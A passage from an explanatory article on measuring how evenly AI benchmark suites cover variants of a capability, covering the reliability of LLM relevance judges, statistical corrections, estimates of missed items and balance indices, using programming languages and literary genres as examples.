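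Haste may have contributed. Annotators received a food order worth up to $20 for about an hour's work. If ten people shared 4,260 judgments equally and each worked for an hour, each judgment took about eight seconds.

Annotators also had real differences of opinion. For the use case "learn differential equations", one item was a request in Spanish for the antiderivative of a function. One annotator called it relevant because solving differential equations requires antiderivatives. Another objected that it tested translation and general mathematics rather than differential equations. Both views are sensible, and the annotators wouldn't have settled their disagreement in a longer session.

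### What disagreement does to an audit

Suppose that a fraction *r* of the items retrieved for a variant are relevant by the standard of careful human raters. The judge accepts a fraction *s* of those, and wrongly accepts a fraction *f* of the rest. The reported share is then:

q = s·r + f·(1 − r)

If *s* and *f* are the same for two variants, the difference between their reported shares is (s − f) times the true difference. For example, if the true shares are 80% for Python and 10% for Go, with *s* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.2, the reported shares would be 76% and 27%, a difference of 49 points instead of 70. Errors like these make a gap look smaller, so an auditor who still finds a large one can be fairly confident that it exists.

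A judge that is more lenient with some variants than with others can distort the comparison. If the true share is 20% for two languages but *f* is 0.05 for one and 0.4 for the other, the reported shares are 22% and 50%. The audit would then show a gap of 28 points between languages with identical coverage. The human study can't rule this out for programming languages or literary genres, because the annotators labelled items for other queries and no human labels were used to check the judge's in the comparison of variants.

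Diddee and colleagues respond to the low agreement by noting that most disputes were between "relevant" and "partially relevant", so people differed in strictness rather than in their basic view of an item. This is reassuring for someone browsing with BenchBrowser, where both labels count as a success, but much less so for a facet audit that counts only "relevant" items, because the disputes then affect which items count.

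They also repeated the labelling with a second judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The two judges' precision scores at *k* = 20 had a rank correlation of 0.795, but Gemini labelled about 49% of items relevant and GPT-5 mini about 57%. Changing the judge would shift many results by several points, so readers shouldn't rely much on a difference of that size between variants. The correlation is also weak evidence that either judge's labels are correct, because language models can make the same errors.

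### Whether LLM labels can replace human ones

Researchers who build search engines have studied this question more than benchmark auditors have. They need to know which documents are relevant to a query, and labeling by hand is slow and expensive. *NormasTCU* (Fernandes, Castro and colleagues, 2026) tested the same version of GPT-5 mini that BenchBrowser uses, with the same three labels. Four auditors at Brazil's Federal Court of Accounts rated 812 pairs of a search query and a legal document, and three language models then rated the same pairs.

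GPT-5 mini labelled far too many pairs of Brazilian legal documents relevant. Of the 360 pairs that every human rater called irrelevant, it labelled only 51% to 53% irrelevant, depending on the prompt. It labelled 251 to 265 pairs relevant, compared with 154 according to the averaged human ratings, so counting only the top label didn't remove the bias. DeepSeek-V3.2 did better, matching the human raters on about 76% of the irrelevant pairs. The models also agreed with one another more than with the humans (kappas of 0.63 to 0.91, against 0.32 to 0.53). Legal documents are very different from code, so these results may not apply to coding benchmarks.

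Search researchers can often tolerate this because they mainly want to know which search engine is best. If a judge is equally generous to all of them, their ranking may not change. In the *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026), automatic labels ranked systems much as human labels did when scores were averaged over all queries, but less reliably for single queries. Fernandes and colleagues found that rankings were well preserved on measures that reward a system for putting good results near the top, but not on precision at 10.

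Both exceptions matter for a facet audit, which usually measures precision and compares different queries on one system rather than different systems on the same queries. Good evidence that LLM labels work for ranking search engines is therefore only weak evidence that they work for comparing Python queries with Go queries.

Wording can cause the uneven leniency that an auditor should worry about. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) added a search query to the start of irrelevant passages. One of their four models then rated most of those passages perfectly relevant, while others were fairly robust. The models had only 3 to 8 billion parameters, and stronger ones may be more robust. Still, a Python task that mentions Java in passing is a good item to check by hand. Yu and colleagues also found less overrating with yes-or-no labels than with four grades, which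 suggests asking the judge a yes-or-no question such as "Does this item require an answer in Java?"

Writing out the relevance criteria also helps. In *Formalized Information Needs Improve Large-Language-Model Relevance Judgments*, Keller, Fröbe and colleagues (2026) gave four models either a bare query or a query with a description and rules for what to include. On one collection, where a language model had written the rules, adding the description and rules reduced the share of documents labelled relevant from 71% to 60%, closer to the human assessors' 44%, and the models agreed with each other more. On an older collection, one judge's agreement with human labels reached a kappa of 0.56 with rules written by people, but 0.31 with rules a model had generated from the query alone. An auditor should therefore write a rule for each variant before the judge sees any items, and the rule should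 cover items that don't specify the language.

*LLMs as Assessors* (2026) aims for a system in which a model assigns the labels it is confident about and humans assign the rest. The models that Yu and colleagues tested were almost as confident when wrong as when right, so this method would have missed many of their errors.

*Comparing Human Expertise and Large Language Models Embeddings in Content Validity Assessment* (Milano, Ponticorvo and Marocco, 2025) compared language models with ten psychology graduate students at matching questionnaire items to personality traits. The students did better on items that describe behaviour, and the models did better on short items such as "I see myself as someone who is talkative". The models matched items to traits by comparing embeddings, so the result is more relevant to BenchBrowser's search than to its judge. The study did not test whether the questionnaire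 leaves out part of a trait.

The students' method could be useful in a benchmark audit. Each expert rates an item as essential, useful but not essential, or not necessary, and only the "essential" votes count. If *n* of *N* experts choose "essential", the item's content validity ratio is:

CVR = (n − N/2) / (N/2)

The content validity ratio runs from −1 to 1, so eight votes out of ten for an item give 0.6 and two out of three give 0.33. The minimum ratio for keeping an item depends on the size of the panel. Scoring items this way makes the strict rule explicit and records how contested each item was, which a single label from a judge doesn't.

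A whole suite is too large to label by hand, but an auditor can have people label a sample for each variant and use it to estimate the judge's error rates separately for Python and Go. The same labels could train a replacement for the judge. *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (2026) describes earlier work in which simple classifiers, trained on 64 to 256 human judgments per topic, agreed with human assessors more than prompted language models did. Treating each language as a topic, six programming languages would need 384 to 1,536 judgments, compared with the 4,260 that Diddee and colleagues collected.

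## Counts, shares and precision: three different measures of coverage

Once the items have relevance labels, an auditor can describe how well a suite covers Go in three ways:

- the count, which is the number of relevant items in the suite
- the share, which is the count divided by the number of items for the whole capability
- precision at k, which is the fraction of the top k search results that are relevant

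Counts, shares and precision can lead to very different conclusions about coverage. In a suite of 1,000 code-generation items, for example, 700 might require Python, 25 Go and 275 other languages. An auditor with a very good search tool looks up each language and reads the top results.

| Figure | Python | Go |
|---|---|---|
| Count | 700 | 25 |
| Share | 70% | 2.5% |
| Precision at 20 | 100% | 100% |
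| Precision at 100 | 100% | 25% |

Python has 28 times as many items as Go, yet precision at 20 is the same for both because the suite has enough Go items to fill all 20 places, and the measure doesn't count items beyond those. If a suite has n relevant items and n is smaller than k, precision at k can't exceed n/k. The ratio of Python's precision to Go's is 4 to 1 at k = 100 and doesn't reach 28 to 1 until k = 700.

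Low precision is also ambiguous. If only two of the top 20 results are in Go, the suite may contain only two Go items, or 25, most of which the search ranked too low. This matters because Diddee and colleagues compare variants by precision.

Count and share also don't always rise and fall together. If the suite's owners add 1,000 Python items, Go's share falls by half, but the suite still has 25 Go items. A 40-item suite with ten Go items has a much larger Go share (25%) but a smaller count.

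Which figure to use depends on how someone will use the suite. The share is Go's weight in the pooled score, so it matters to someone who reads only that score. The count matters to someone who plans to score models on the Go items alone. Precision mainly indicates how much irrelevant material someone browsing the results will have to skip.

### Why the number of items matters

If a model passes a fraction p of n independent items, the standard error of its pass rate is:

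SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

The standard error is roughly how far the observed rate typically falls from the rate the model would achieve on an unlimited supply of similar items. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends printing the standard error and the number of items beside every score.

| Items | Standard error at p = 0.5 | 95% interval if the model passes every item |
|---|---|---|
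| 700 | 2 points | 99.5% to 100% |
| 25 | 10 points | 87% to 100% |
| 3 | 29 points | 44% to 100% |

The last column uses the Wilson interval instead, because the formula breaks down for perfect scores. If a model passes three items out of three, p(1 − p) is zero, and the formula implies that the result is certain. When every answer is right, the lower end of the 95% Wilson interval is n/(n + 3.84), which is 44% for three items. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends this interval or a Bayesian one for small sets of items. In its simulations with 100 items, the usual "95%" intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The paper also points out that FrontierMath, a benchmark of about 300 hard mathematics problems, has 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems.

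Small counts make it especially hard to choose between models. Suppose two models each pass about half of the 25 Go items. If their results are independent, the standard error of the difference is 14 points, so one model would have to lead by about 28 points for the difference to be significant at the 95% level. Miller shows that comparing the models item by item helps, because models tend to fail the same items. With a correlation of 0.5 between their results, a lead of about 20 points would be enough. With the same correlation on the 700 Python items, the required lead falls below 4 points.

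An auditor can set a minimum number of items per variant from the precision required. To estimate a variant's pass rate to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence, when the rate is near 50%, the auditor needs about 96 independent items for that variant, however many items the other variants have.

### What makes a count wrong

A count is too low when the search misses items or stops too early. An auditor who reads only the top 100 results for each language can't count more than 100 Python items, even if the suite has 700.

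Counting one item toward several variants inflates their counts, especially for rare variants, so it is safer to list separately any items that don't specify a language.

Near-duplicates inflate a count less obviously, because each one is a genuine item but adds little new information. Miller's example, MGSM, has 2,500 mathematics items but only 250 different questions, each in several languages. When Miller allowed for this repetition, one model's standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points, so the 2,500 items were worth about as much as 700 independent ones. If the 25 Go items were five problems in five wordings each, they would be worth between five and 25 independent items, depending on how similarly a model did on different wordings of the same problem.

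Judge errors can push a count either way, but an auditor who knows the judge's error rates can correct for them.

### Correcting for the judge's errors

Epidemiologists have the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. They describe the test by its sensitivity (the fraction of true cases it detects) and its specificity (the fraction of non-cases it correctly clears). For an LLM judge, sensitivity is s and specificity is 1 − f in the earlier formula for the reported share, q = s·r + f·(1 − r). Solving for the true share, r, gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

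r = (q − f)/(s − f)

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.88 and a specificity of 0.96 reads all 1,000 items and decides whether each requires Go. It accepts 22 of the 25 Go items and 39 of the 975 others, for a total of 61. The observed share is therefore 6.1%, and the correction gives (0.061 − 0.04)/(0.88 − 0.04) = 0.025, or 25 items.

With the same error rates for Python, the judge would accept 616 Python items and 12 others, a share of 62.8%, which the formula corrects to 70%. Without the correction, Python would appear to have about ten times as many items as Go instead of 28 times. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) explain in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that judge errors raise low shares and reduce high ones. For this judge, the two effects balance at a true share of 25%.

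The correction depends on accurate error rates, which have to be estimated from items that people have labelled. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants tested positive for HIV. The correction lowers the estimated prevalence from 5.3% to 2.4%, but the corrected estimate has a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty arises because the specificity estimate came from only 32 people without HIV.

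An auditor is in much the same position with rare variants. If people had labelled 100 irrelevant items to estimate the judge's specificity, the corrected Go count would be 25 items with a standard error of more than 20. It would be easier to read the 61 items that the judge accepted and remove the 39 wrong ones. The formula is more useful for Python, where reading 628 items would be tedious and an error of 20 hardly matters.

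Using one set of error rates for every language is risky. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied the equivalent shortcut of measuring a judge's errors on one model's answers and reusing the result for another model. The formula divides by s − f, which is small for a poor judge, so a small mismatch in error rates can become a large error in the estimate. On a set of biology questions, the same judge had an s − f of 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on the other's. Sharing the error rates could even reverse the two models' ranking.

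Researchers sometimes apply a judge's error rates to cases where those rates weren't measured. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) corrects a judge's labels for 65,704 pairs from peer reviews, using a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968. The labelled sample contained no pairs in which both reviewers were human, so the correction assumes that the same rates hold for those pairs, which the paper acknowledges is plausible but untested. An auditor who measured a judge's error rates on Python and applied them to Go would be making a similar assumption.

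An impossible corrected share is a warning sign. For example, if this judge accepted only 3% of the items for some language, the corrected share would be about −1%. That can happen by chance when the true share is near zero, but it can also mean that the error rates are wrong for that language.

### Estimating what the search missed

Hand-checking the accepted items doesn't recover the relevant ones that the judge rejected or the search never returned. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) describes drawing random samples from both the retrieved and the unretrieved items and having people label them. This works well for common variants. But the judge in the example rejected 939 items, of which three were in Go, and a random sample of 100 rejected items would probably contain none of the three.

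Rarer items require much larger samples. According to *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021), estimating the fraction of relevant documents found to within 5 percentage points requires a sample with about 385 relevant documents. If 1% of the collection is relevant, that means reading about 38,500 documents. A suite with 25 Go items has too few to provide the 385 needed for that precision.

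Search researchers usually rely on pooling instead. They run several search methods, merge the top results from each and have people judge the merged list. *Searching for Scientific Evidence in a Pandemic* (2021), an overview of a search evaluation on COVID-19 literature, explains that search systems try to put relevant documents near the top, so their combined top results should contain most of them. Two ranking methods can be enough to start with, as in *Establishing a Foundation for Tetun Ad-Hoc Text Retrieval* (2024), which merged their results and gave assessors the top 100 documents for each query.

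The methods should differ as much as possible. *On the Reliability of Test Collections for Evaluating Systems of Different Types* (2020) compared neural search with traditional methods. Neural search found more relevant short passages at every depth, but for whole documents the traditional methods overtook it further down the list. For Go, an auditor might combine a semantic search with a keyword search for "package main", which appears at the top of many Go programs.

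Diddee and colleagues also pooled results, taking the top 80 from each search method and combining the items judged relevant. They used the pool to compare the methods, not to estimate how many relevant items the suite contained.

The overlap between two searches makes such an estimate possible. Suppose the keyword search finds 15 Go items and the semantic search finds 20, with 12 in both lists. The keyword search therefore found 12 of the semantic search's 20 items, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all the Go items in the suite, its 15 items imply a total of 25. In symbols:

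N ≈ (N₁ × N₂)/N₁₂ = (15 × 20)/12 = 25

Together the searches found 15 + 20 − 12 = 23 different items, so they missed about two. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many of them turn up in a second catch.

With numbers this small, the simple formula can be too optimistic. Webster and Kemp (2012), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, derive a more careful one:

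expected number missed = (N₁ − N₁₂ + 1)(N₂ − N₁₂ + 1)/(N₁₂ − 2)

For the Go searches, this gives an estimated 3.6 missed items, with a standard deviation of 3.3. Under the full probability distribution, there is a 95% chance that the searches missed ten or fewer items, so the suite probably has between 23 and 33 Go items if the method's assumptions hold.

The main assumption is that all items are equally easy to find, which is seldom true. Both searches can easily find an item that says "write this in Go", but both may miss one that contains only a fragment of unlabelled code. This makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low, so 25 is best treated as a minimum.

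False matches have the opposite effect. If the semantic search's list also contained five items that weren't in Go, the simple estimate would rise from 25 to 31, because false matches lengthen one list without adding to the overlap. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) tested this against a complete record of 88,003 uses in a body of computer-checked mathematics, and found that false matches multiplied the estimate by 1 divided by the text search's precision. The auditor should therefore remove false matches by hand before calculating the overlap.

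With more than two searches, an auditor can use Chao's estimator. In its simplest form, it estimates that the searches missed at least f₁²/(2f₂) items, where f₁ is the number of items that only one search found and f₂ is the number that exactly two found. If six Go items turned up in one search and four turned up in two, the estimate would be at least 4.5 missed items. In *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review*, Bron, van der Heijden and colleagues (2024) used versions of the estimator to decide when people screening documents could stop, and it performed well on several datasets. They note that the common shortcut of stopping after 50 or 200 irrelevant documents in a row often misses too many relevant documents or saves little work.

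A simpler check is to remove one search from the pool and see how many items disappear. If a keyword search found eight Go items that no other search did, another kind of search might well find more. *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?* (2022) warns that this check can reveal a problem but can't rule one out, since it uses only the searches already in the pool.

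### What to report for each variant

An entry for Go in the invented suite might look like this:

| Figure | Entry for Go |
|---|---|
| Count | 23 items confirmed by hand, from 19 distinct problems |
| Interval | 23 to 33 items, allowing for missed ones |
| Share | 2.3% of 1,000 code-generation items, or up to 3.3% |
| Search depth | All keyword matches and the top 100 semantic results, with the last Go item at rank 61 |
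| Sample items | Five chosen at random, plus two borderline cases |

The rank of the last relevant item helps readers judge whether the search went deep enough. If the last Go item had been at rank 98, the auditor should have kept reading. The depth can differ between languages, since Python needs at least 700 results and Go far fewer, but the auditor should use the same rule for when to stop.

Sample items let readers check what the auditor counted. A bare count could easily include Go tasks that ask for a description of code, like those in *Assessing Small Language Models for Code Generation*, but anyone who read two or three of the tasks would notice the problem.

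## The spread between variants: how it is measured and what has been found

Diddee and colleagues searched about 70,000 benchmark items for "write a function in Python", and an LLM judge labelled 87% of the results relevant. When "Go" replaced "Python", the figure was 10%. Both searches were part of an experiment that audited about 20 capabilities, from debugging to workout design. The published figures give precision, the share of results judged relevant, rather than the number of relevant items, so the size of each gap needs careful interpretation.

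### The twenty-capability experiment

For each variant, the search used a query that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written. Queries for one capability share a template, such as "write a … story". Diddee and colleagues report the fraction of retrieved items that the judge labelled fully relevant. (The plan was for 20 capabilities with six variants each, or 120 variants. The published tables have 121, across 21 capabilities, and a chart adds a 22nd facet, type of cuisine.)

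| Programming language | Python | C++ | Rust | JavaScript | Java | Go |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction relevant | 0.867 | 0.741 | 0.478 | 0.346 | 0.286 | 0.100 |

| Literary genre | Fantasy | Science fiction | Mystery | Romance | Horror | Historical fiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction relevant | 0.759 | 0.679 | 0.654 | 0.625 | 0.583 | 0.517 |

In debugging, scores are high for syntax errors (0.867), runtime errors (0.714) and logic errors (0.690), but much lower for security vulnerabilities (0.393), performance issues (0.357) and memory leaks (0.269). In workout design, rehabilitation scores 0.500, and the other five goals range from 0.111 for flexibility to 0.273 for weight loss.

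Diddee and colleagues describe the low scorers as "equally legitimate but less conventional" than the high ones. That description fits Go and historical fiction, but not every low scorer. JavaScript is one of the most widely used programming languages, yet it scores below Rust. Spanish (0.379) scores below German (0.586) as a target for translation. As output formats, bullet lists (0.414) score below YAML (0.448), which is mostly used for configuration files. Either benchmarks depart from everyday use in odd ways, or part of the variation is noise.

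### Range and ratio

The simplest measures of spread use only the best-covered and worst-covered variants:

range = highest − lowest

ratio = highest / lowest

For programming languages, the range is 0.867 − 0.100 = 0.767 and the ratio is 8.7. For literary genres, they are 0.242 and 1.5.

| Capability | Highest | Lowest | Range | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code generation | Python, 0.867 | Go, 0.100 | 0.767 | 8.7 |
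| Debugging | Syntax error, 0.867 | Memory leak, 0.269 | 0.598 | 3.2 |
| Summarisation | Legal memo, 1.000 | Academic abstract, 0.440 | 0.560 | 2.3 |
| Workout design | Rehabilitation, 0.500 | Flexibility, 0.111 | 0.389 | 4.5 |
| Translation | Chinese, 0.600 | Arabic, 0.276 | 0.324 | 2.2 |
| Creative writing | Fantasy, 0.759 | Historical fiction, 0.517 | 0.242 | 1.5 |
| Legal documents | Partnership agreement, 0.385 | Terms of service, 0.182 | 0.203 | 2.1 |

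Code generation, the best-known example, has the largest range and ratio of all 21 capabilities. The median capability has a range of 0.33 and a ratio of 2.3.

The range and the ratio can rank capabilities differently. Workout design, for example, has a higher ratio than debugging but a much smaller range. The ratio is very sensitive to small changes in the lowest figure. If Go's figure were 0.133 instead of 0.100, the ratio would fall from 8.7 to 6.5, while the range would hardly change. If Go's figure were zero, the ratio would be undefined. The range's weakness is that a drop from 90% to 70% counts the same as a drop from 20% to zero, although only the second leaves a variant untested.

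Neither measure reflects the overall level of coverage. Legal documents have the smallest range of the 21, but their best-covered variant reaches only 0.385, and a suite with no legal items would have a range of zero. An auditor should therefore report each variant's coverage alongside the spread.

The range also depends on the number of variants, because adding a variant can widen it but never narrow it. A capability with four variants, such as product reviews, therefore has fewer chances to look uneven than one with six. When a list mixes several facets, as the trip-planning list does, it is unclear which of them the range describes.

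### Webb's index of balance

Educational testing has a measure that uses every variant rather than just two. American states publish standards for what students should learn, divide each standard into objectives, and check whether their tests match. The education researcher Norman Webb, in *Webb Alignment Criteria*, gives four criteria for a good match. One of them, balance of representation, concerns how evenly a standard's items are spread over its objectives. In a benchmark audit, the capability corresponds to the standard and the variants to the objectives. In symbols, the index is:

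B = 1 − ½ (|1/V − n₁/N| + |1/V − n₂/N| + … )

V is the number of variants that have at least one item, each n is the number of items for one of those variants, and N is the total number of items. The formula gives one minus the total variation distance between the actual shares and equal shares. The shares have to add up to 1, so they must be calculated from counts. The six precision figures for programming languages can't be used as shares because each is a fraction of a different list, and together they add up to 2.8.

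Here is the index for four invented suites:

| Suite | Python | C++ | Rust | JavaScript | Java | Go | Webb's index | Index with V = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| B | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| C | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| D | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.17 |

In suite A, an equal share would be 16.7%. Python has 75%, which is 58.3 points above that, and each of the other five has 5%, which is 11.7 points below it. The differences add up to 116.7 points. Half of that is 58.3, so the index is 1 − 0.583 = 0.42. Webb counts 0.7 or more as acceptable and 0.6 to 0.7 as weak, so suite A fails.

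Variants with no items drop out of the calculation, as suites C and D show, because V counts only variants that have at least one. Deleting the last two Go items from suite B therefore raises its index from 0.84 to 1, the score for perfect balance, and an all-Python suite also scores 1. Setting V to 6, as in the last column, fixes this.

Webb has a separate criterion for missing objectives, called range of knowledge, which requires at least half of a standard's objectives to have an item. The all-Python suite fails because it covers only one of the six languages, while Suite C covers five and passes, although it would be useless to a Go programmer.

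Measures based only on the items present tend not to detect missing ones. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, deliberately damaged 60 rubrics (lists of criteria for marking an AI system's work). When they deleted half of a rubric's criteria, a measure of how essential the remaining criteria were held steady.

Webb also asks for at least six items per standard. This number comes from an estimate that two equivalent tests, each with six items on a standard, would agree on whether a student has mastered it for about 63% of students. Coin tosses would agree for 50%, so six items is a lenient minimum. It is also far fewer than the 96 items an auditor needs to estimate a model's pass rate on one variant to within ten points. *Issues Related to Judging the Alignment of Curriculum Standards and Assessments* describes the cut-offs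 for all four criteria as pragmatic decisions that may need to change with the purpose of the test, so there is no particular reason to use the 0.7 cut-off for benchmarks.

The index also depends on the quality of the labels behind the counts. In *Alignment of mathematics state-level standards and assessments*, Webb, Herman and Webb (2006) accounted for disagreement between the reviewers who matched test items to standards. This made the match look weaker and changed the relative coverage of particular standards.

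### How many items lie behind each percentage

Diddee and colleagues describe a "sharp drop in the number of available examples" between Python and Go, but their tables give the percentage of retrieved items, not the number. Readers can make a good guess at the numbers from how the percentages round.

Fantasy's 0.759, for example, can't come from a list of 20, because any score from such a list would be a multiple of 0.05. The simplest fraction that rounds to it is 22/29. Historical fiction's 0.517 matches 15/29, and C++'s 0.741 matches 20/27. All 121 published values match some fraction with a denominator of 30 or less, whereas only about 28% of three-decimal numbers between 0 and 1 do. The most likely explanation is that each search returned 30 items and the filter then removed a few. This is an inference from the rounding, since Diddee and colleagues don't state the list lengths for this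 experiment.

| Language | Published value | Likely fraction | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 0.867 | 26/30 | 70% to 95% |
| C++ | 0.741 | 20/27 | 55% to 87% |
| Rust | 0.478 | 11/23 | 29% to 67% |
| JavaScript | 0.346 | 9/26 | 19% to 54% |
| Java | 0.286 | 8/28 | 15% to 47% |
| Go | 0.100 | 3/30 | 3% to 26% |

Some of these fractions aren't unique. Go's could also be 2/20 or 1/10, which would make its interval wider still.

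If the fractions are right, some of the differences in percentages mostly disappear in the counts. Rust has a count of 11 (48%), JavaScript 9 (35%) and Java 8 (29%). Rust's percentage is higher partly because the filter removed more of its results.

For Python, the percentage hides a difference in the other direction, because a list of 30 can't hold more than 30 Python items, while HumanEval alone has 164. If the index has three Go items, Python has more than 50 times as many, not 8.7 times. Webb's index would also be misleading here. The six counts in the table give 0.74, which is acceptable by Webb's standard, but replacing Python's 26 with 164 lowers it to 0.40.

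### Which gaps are larger than chance

The intervals above assume a random sample, but these are the top results of a search, so the intervals show only roughly how much the figures would change with a different but similar set of items. Even so, the 77-point gap between Python and Go is about nine standard errors, too large for any reasonable allowance for sampling to remove.

The gap between fantasy and historical fiction is 24 points with a standard error of 12, or about two standard errors. That would be borderline for two genres chosen in advance, but these are the highest and lowest of six, picked after seeing the results. If all six genres had the same underlying rate (64%, their pooled average), chance alone would separate the highest from the lowest by about 24 points on average. The genre figures are therefore about what we would expect if the suites covered all six genres equally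 well. They don't prove that coverage is equal, because a moderate gap could easily go unnoticed with fewer than 30 items per genre.

The same reasoning gives a rough threshold for the other capabilities. With about 27 items per variant, six equally covered variants would produce a range above 0.39 only about one time in 20. Eight capabilities have ranges clearly above that: code generation, debugging, summarisation, instruction following, research methodology, trip planning, mathematical word problems and email. Presentation slides and workout design are right at the threshold, and the remaining eleven, including translation and legal documents, are below it.

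Diddee and colleagues conclude that "Most capabilities show sharp disparities", but these sample sizes are too small to support that. Roughly a third to a half of the capabilities show sharp disparities.

The facet experiment, as Diddee and colleagues describe it, has one query per variant. In their separate comparison of model rankings, they wrote five descriptions of each use case to allow for differences in wording. Running "write a function in Java" alongside four paraphrases would show how much Java's figure depends on phrasing, and longer lists would narrow the intervals.

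### How C++ scored so high

HumanEval, the only programming benchmark in the published list, is all Python, yet the judge labelled 74% of the C++ results relevant.

The index may contain a couple of dozen C++ tasks, since it includes collections of mixed user requests such as AlpacaEval. Diddee and colleagues name several more of these collections, such as MT-Bench and Vicuna, in a table of scoring methods. A precision of 74% is compatible with very thin coverage, because twenty C++ requests would be enough to produce it and would make up only 0.03% of the 70,000 items.

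Or the judge may have given C++ credit for Python tasks, or for puzzles that name no language, as it may have done for Java. But Go should then have benefited just as much, so this explanation requires the judge to have been generous to C++ and strict with Go.

That is more plausible than it sounds, because the judge's strictness clearly varied between queries. Diddee and colleagues compared its labels with the majority view of the human annotators on the topics, skills and applications. The judge gave the top label to 81% of the items that most annotators called relevant and to 42% of the items they rated lower. Putting those rates into the Rogan–Gladen formula for Go gives (0.10 − 0.42)/(0.81 − 0.42) = −0.82, an impossible share. The judge must have been much stricter on the Go results than on the items in the human study. It is unknown whether it was equally strict on the C++ results.

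If the tasks are in C++, the suites have some coverage of C++ and almost none of Go. If they are mostly in Python, the difference between C++ and Go is an artefact, and the suites cover Python and little else. Reading the 27 results would show which explanation is right in a few minutes, and anyone can run the query because BenchBrowser is public.

The gap between Python and Go doesn't depend on the answer. Python has a whole benchmark in the index, and any undeserved credit for Go would only have made the gap look smaller.

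### The keyword control

Diddee and colleagues tested whether the gaps between variants arose because semantic search is worse at finding items for some variants than for others. They repeated the audit with BM25, a standard formula that ranks texts by the words they share with the query, and accepted only items that contained the variant's name. They report the same pattern of large gaps and conclude that the gaps come from the benchmarks' contents rather than from the search tool.

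The BM25 control doesn't use embeddings, so a quirk in how the embedding model represents "memory leak" can't be the whole reason memory leaks score badly.

The keyword search doesn't rule out a biased judge, because an LLM still decides which matches are relevant. If the LLM applies a looser standard to C++ than to Go, both searches will show a gap between the two languages. The keyword search also doesn't test the list of variants, because both searches use the same list.

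Keyword search is also biased, and for Go the bias is in the same direction as the original result. Most matches for "Go" will be the verb, so the judge will reject them even if the suite has plenty of Go tasks. For historical fiction, the control has the opposite problem of missing valid items, such as a request for a story about a spy at the court of Henry VIII that doesn't use the words "historical fiction".

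The two searches may also agree less closely than "the same trends" suggests. Diddee and colleagues order the capabilities in the semantic search chart by their best-covered variant, with debugging sixth and legal documents 21st. If the keyword chart lists the capabilities in the same order, keyword search ranks debugging 15th and legal documents seventh. Both searches find gaps, but they differ considerably on which capabilities are well covered.

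A more convincing control for Go would be to search for code such as "package main" instead of the language's name, and have a programmer read the matches.

Diddee and colleagues call the judge's labels a preliminary signal and offer the results as a way to spot disparities that practitioners can then inspect. They think deciding which variants deserve more items would require people to choose the facets and review the retrieved items. They also note that the tool can reveal gaps only in the benchmarks it indexes. Go's 10% therefore applies only to this collection, whose published list doesn't include AutoCodeBench or any other benchmark with a substantial set of Go problems.

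## Even coverage or coverage in proportion to use

The suites that Diddee and colleagues searched have far more Python items than Go items, but far more people write Python than Go. A gap between two variants is a fault only if they should have similar coverage. An auditor therefore has to choose a reference distribution, which is the share of items each variant should have, given what people will use the score for.

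### Three standards

A benchmark could cover every variant equally, or it could cover each in proportion to its use, meaning how often people ask for it, or its importance, meaning how much depends on getting it right.

Suppose a company is choosing a model for debugging. Of the bugs in its records, 60% are syntax errors, 35% are logic errors and 5% are security flaws. It estimates that an unfixed logic error costs four times as much as an unfixed syntax error, and an unfixed security flaw 40 times as much. Multiplying each percentage by its relative cost gives 60 for syntax errors, 140 for logic errors and 200 for security flaws, which total 400.

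| Standard | Syntax errors | Logic errors | Security flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Use | 60% | 35% | 5% |
| Importance (use × cost) | 15% | 35% | 50% |

The right standard depends on what the company wants the score to measure. If the shares match use, the score estimates the chance that the model will fix a bug picked at random from the company's records. If they match use times cost, a score of 80% means the model would prevent about 80% of the total cost of the bugs. If the shares are equal, the score is an average over types of error, which makes sense for someone who doesn't know which types they will face.

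Equal shares are practical because they require no data about users. *SWE-JOURNEY* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested coding assistants with four kinds of simulated user, from people who can't program to software architects. It gave each kind equal weight in the overall result, without claiming that each makes up a quarter of real users.

But with equal shares, how much coverage a language gets depends on how the auditor draws up the list. If the list is Python, Go and "JavaScript or TypeScript", each entry gets a third of the items. If JavaScript and TypeScript are separate entries, they together get half instead of a third, although nothing about the languages or their users has changed.

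Researchers in school testing have had the same argument. Martone and Sireci (2009) report the objection that Webb's index of balance rewards equal representation even if one area deserves more emphasis. The education organisation Achieve has another method, in which experts judge whether a test gives topics the same relative importance as the official standards. When researchers applied this method in five American states, they found too many items on the less important objectives and too few on the most challenging ones.

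Importance is hard to judge, and even experts can assign weights that don't reflect it. Aich and colleagues compared the weights in 48 expert-written marking schemes with judgments of which criteria were essential, made by a language model playing a panel of five experts. In ten of the schemes, less essential criteria tended to get more weight. Some of the disagreement may be the model's mistake.

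### Measuring the distance from a standard

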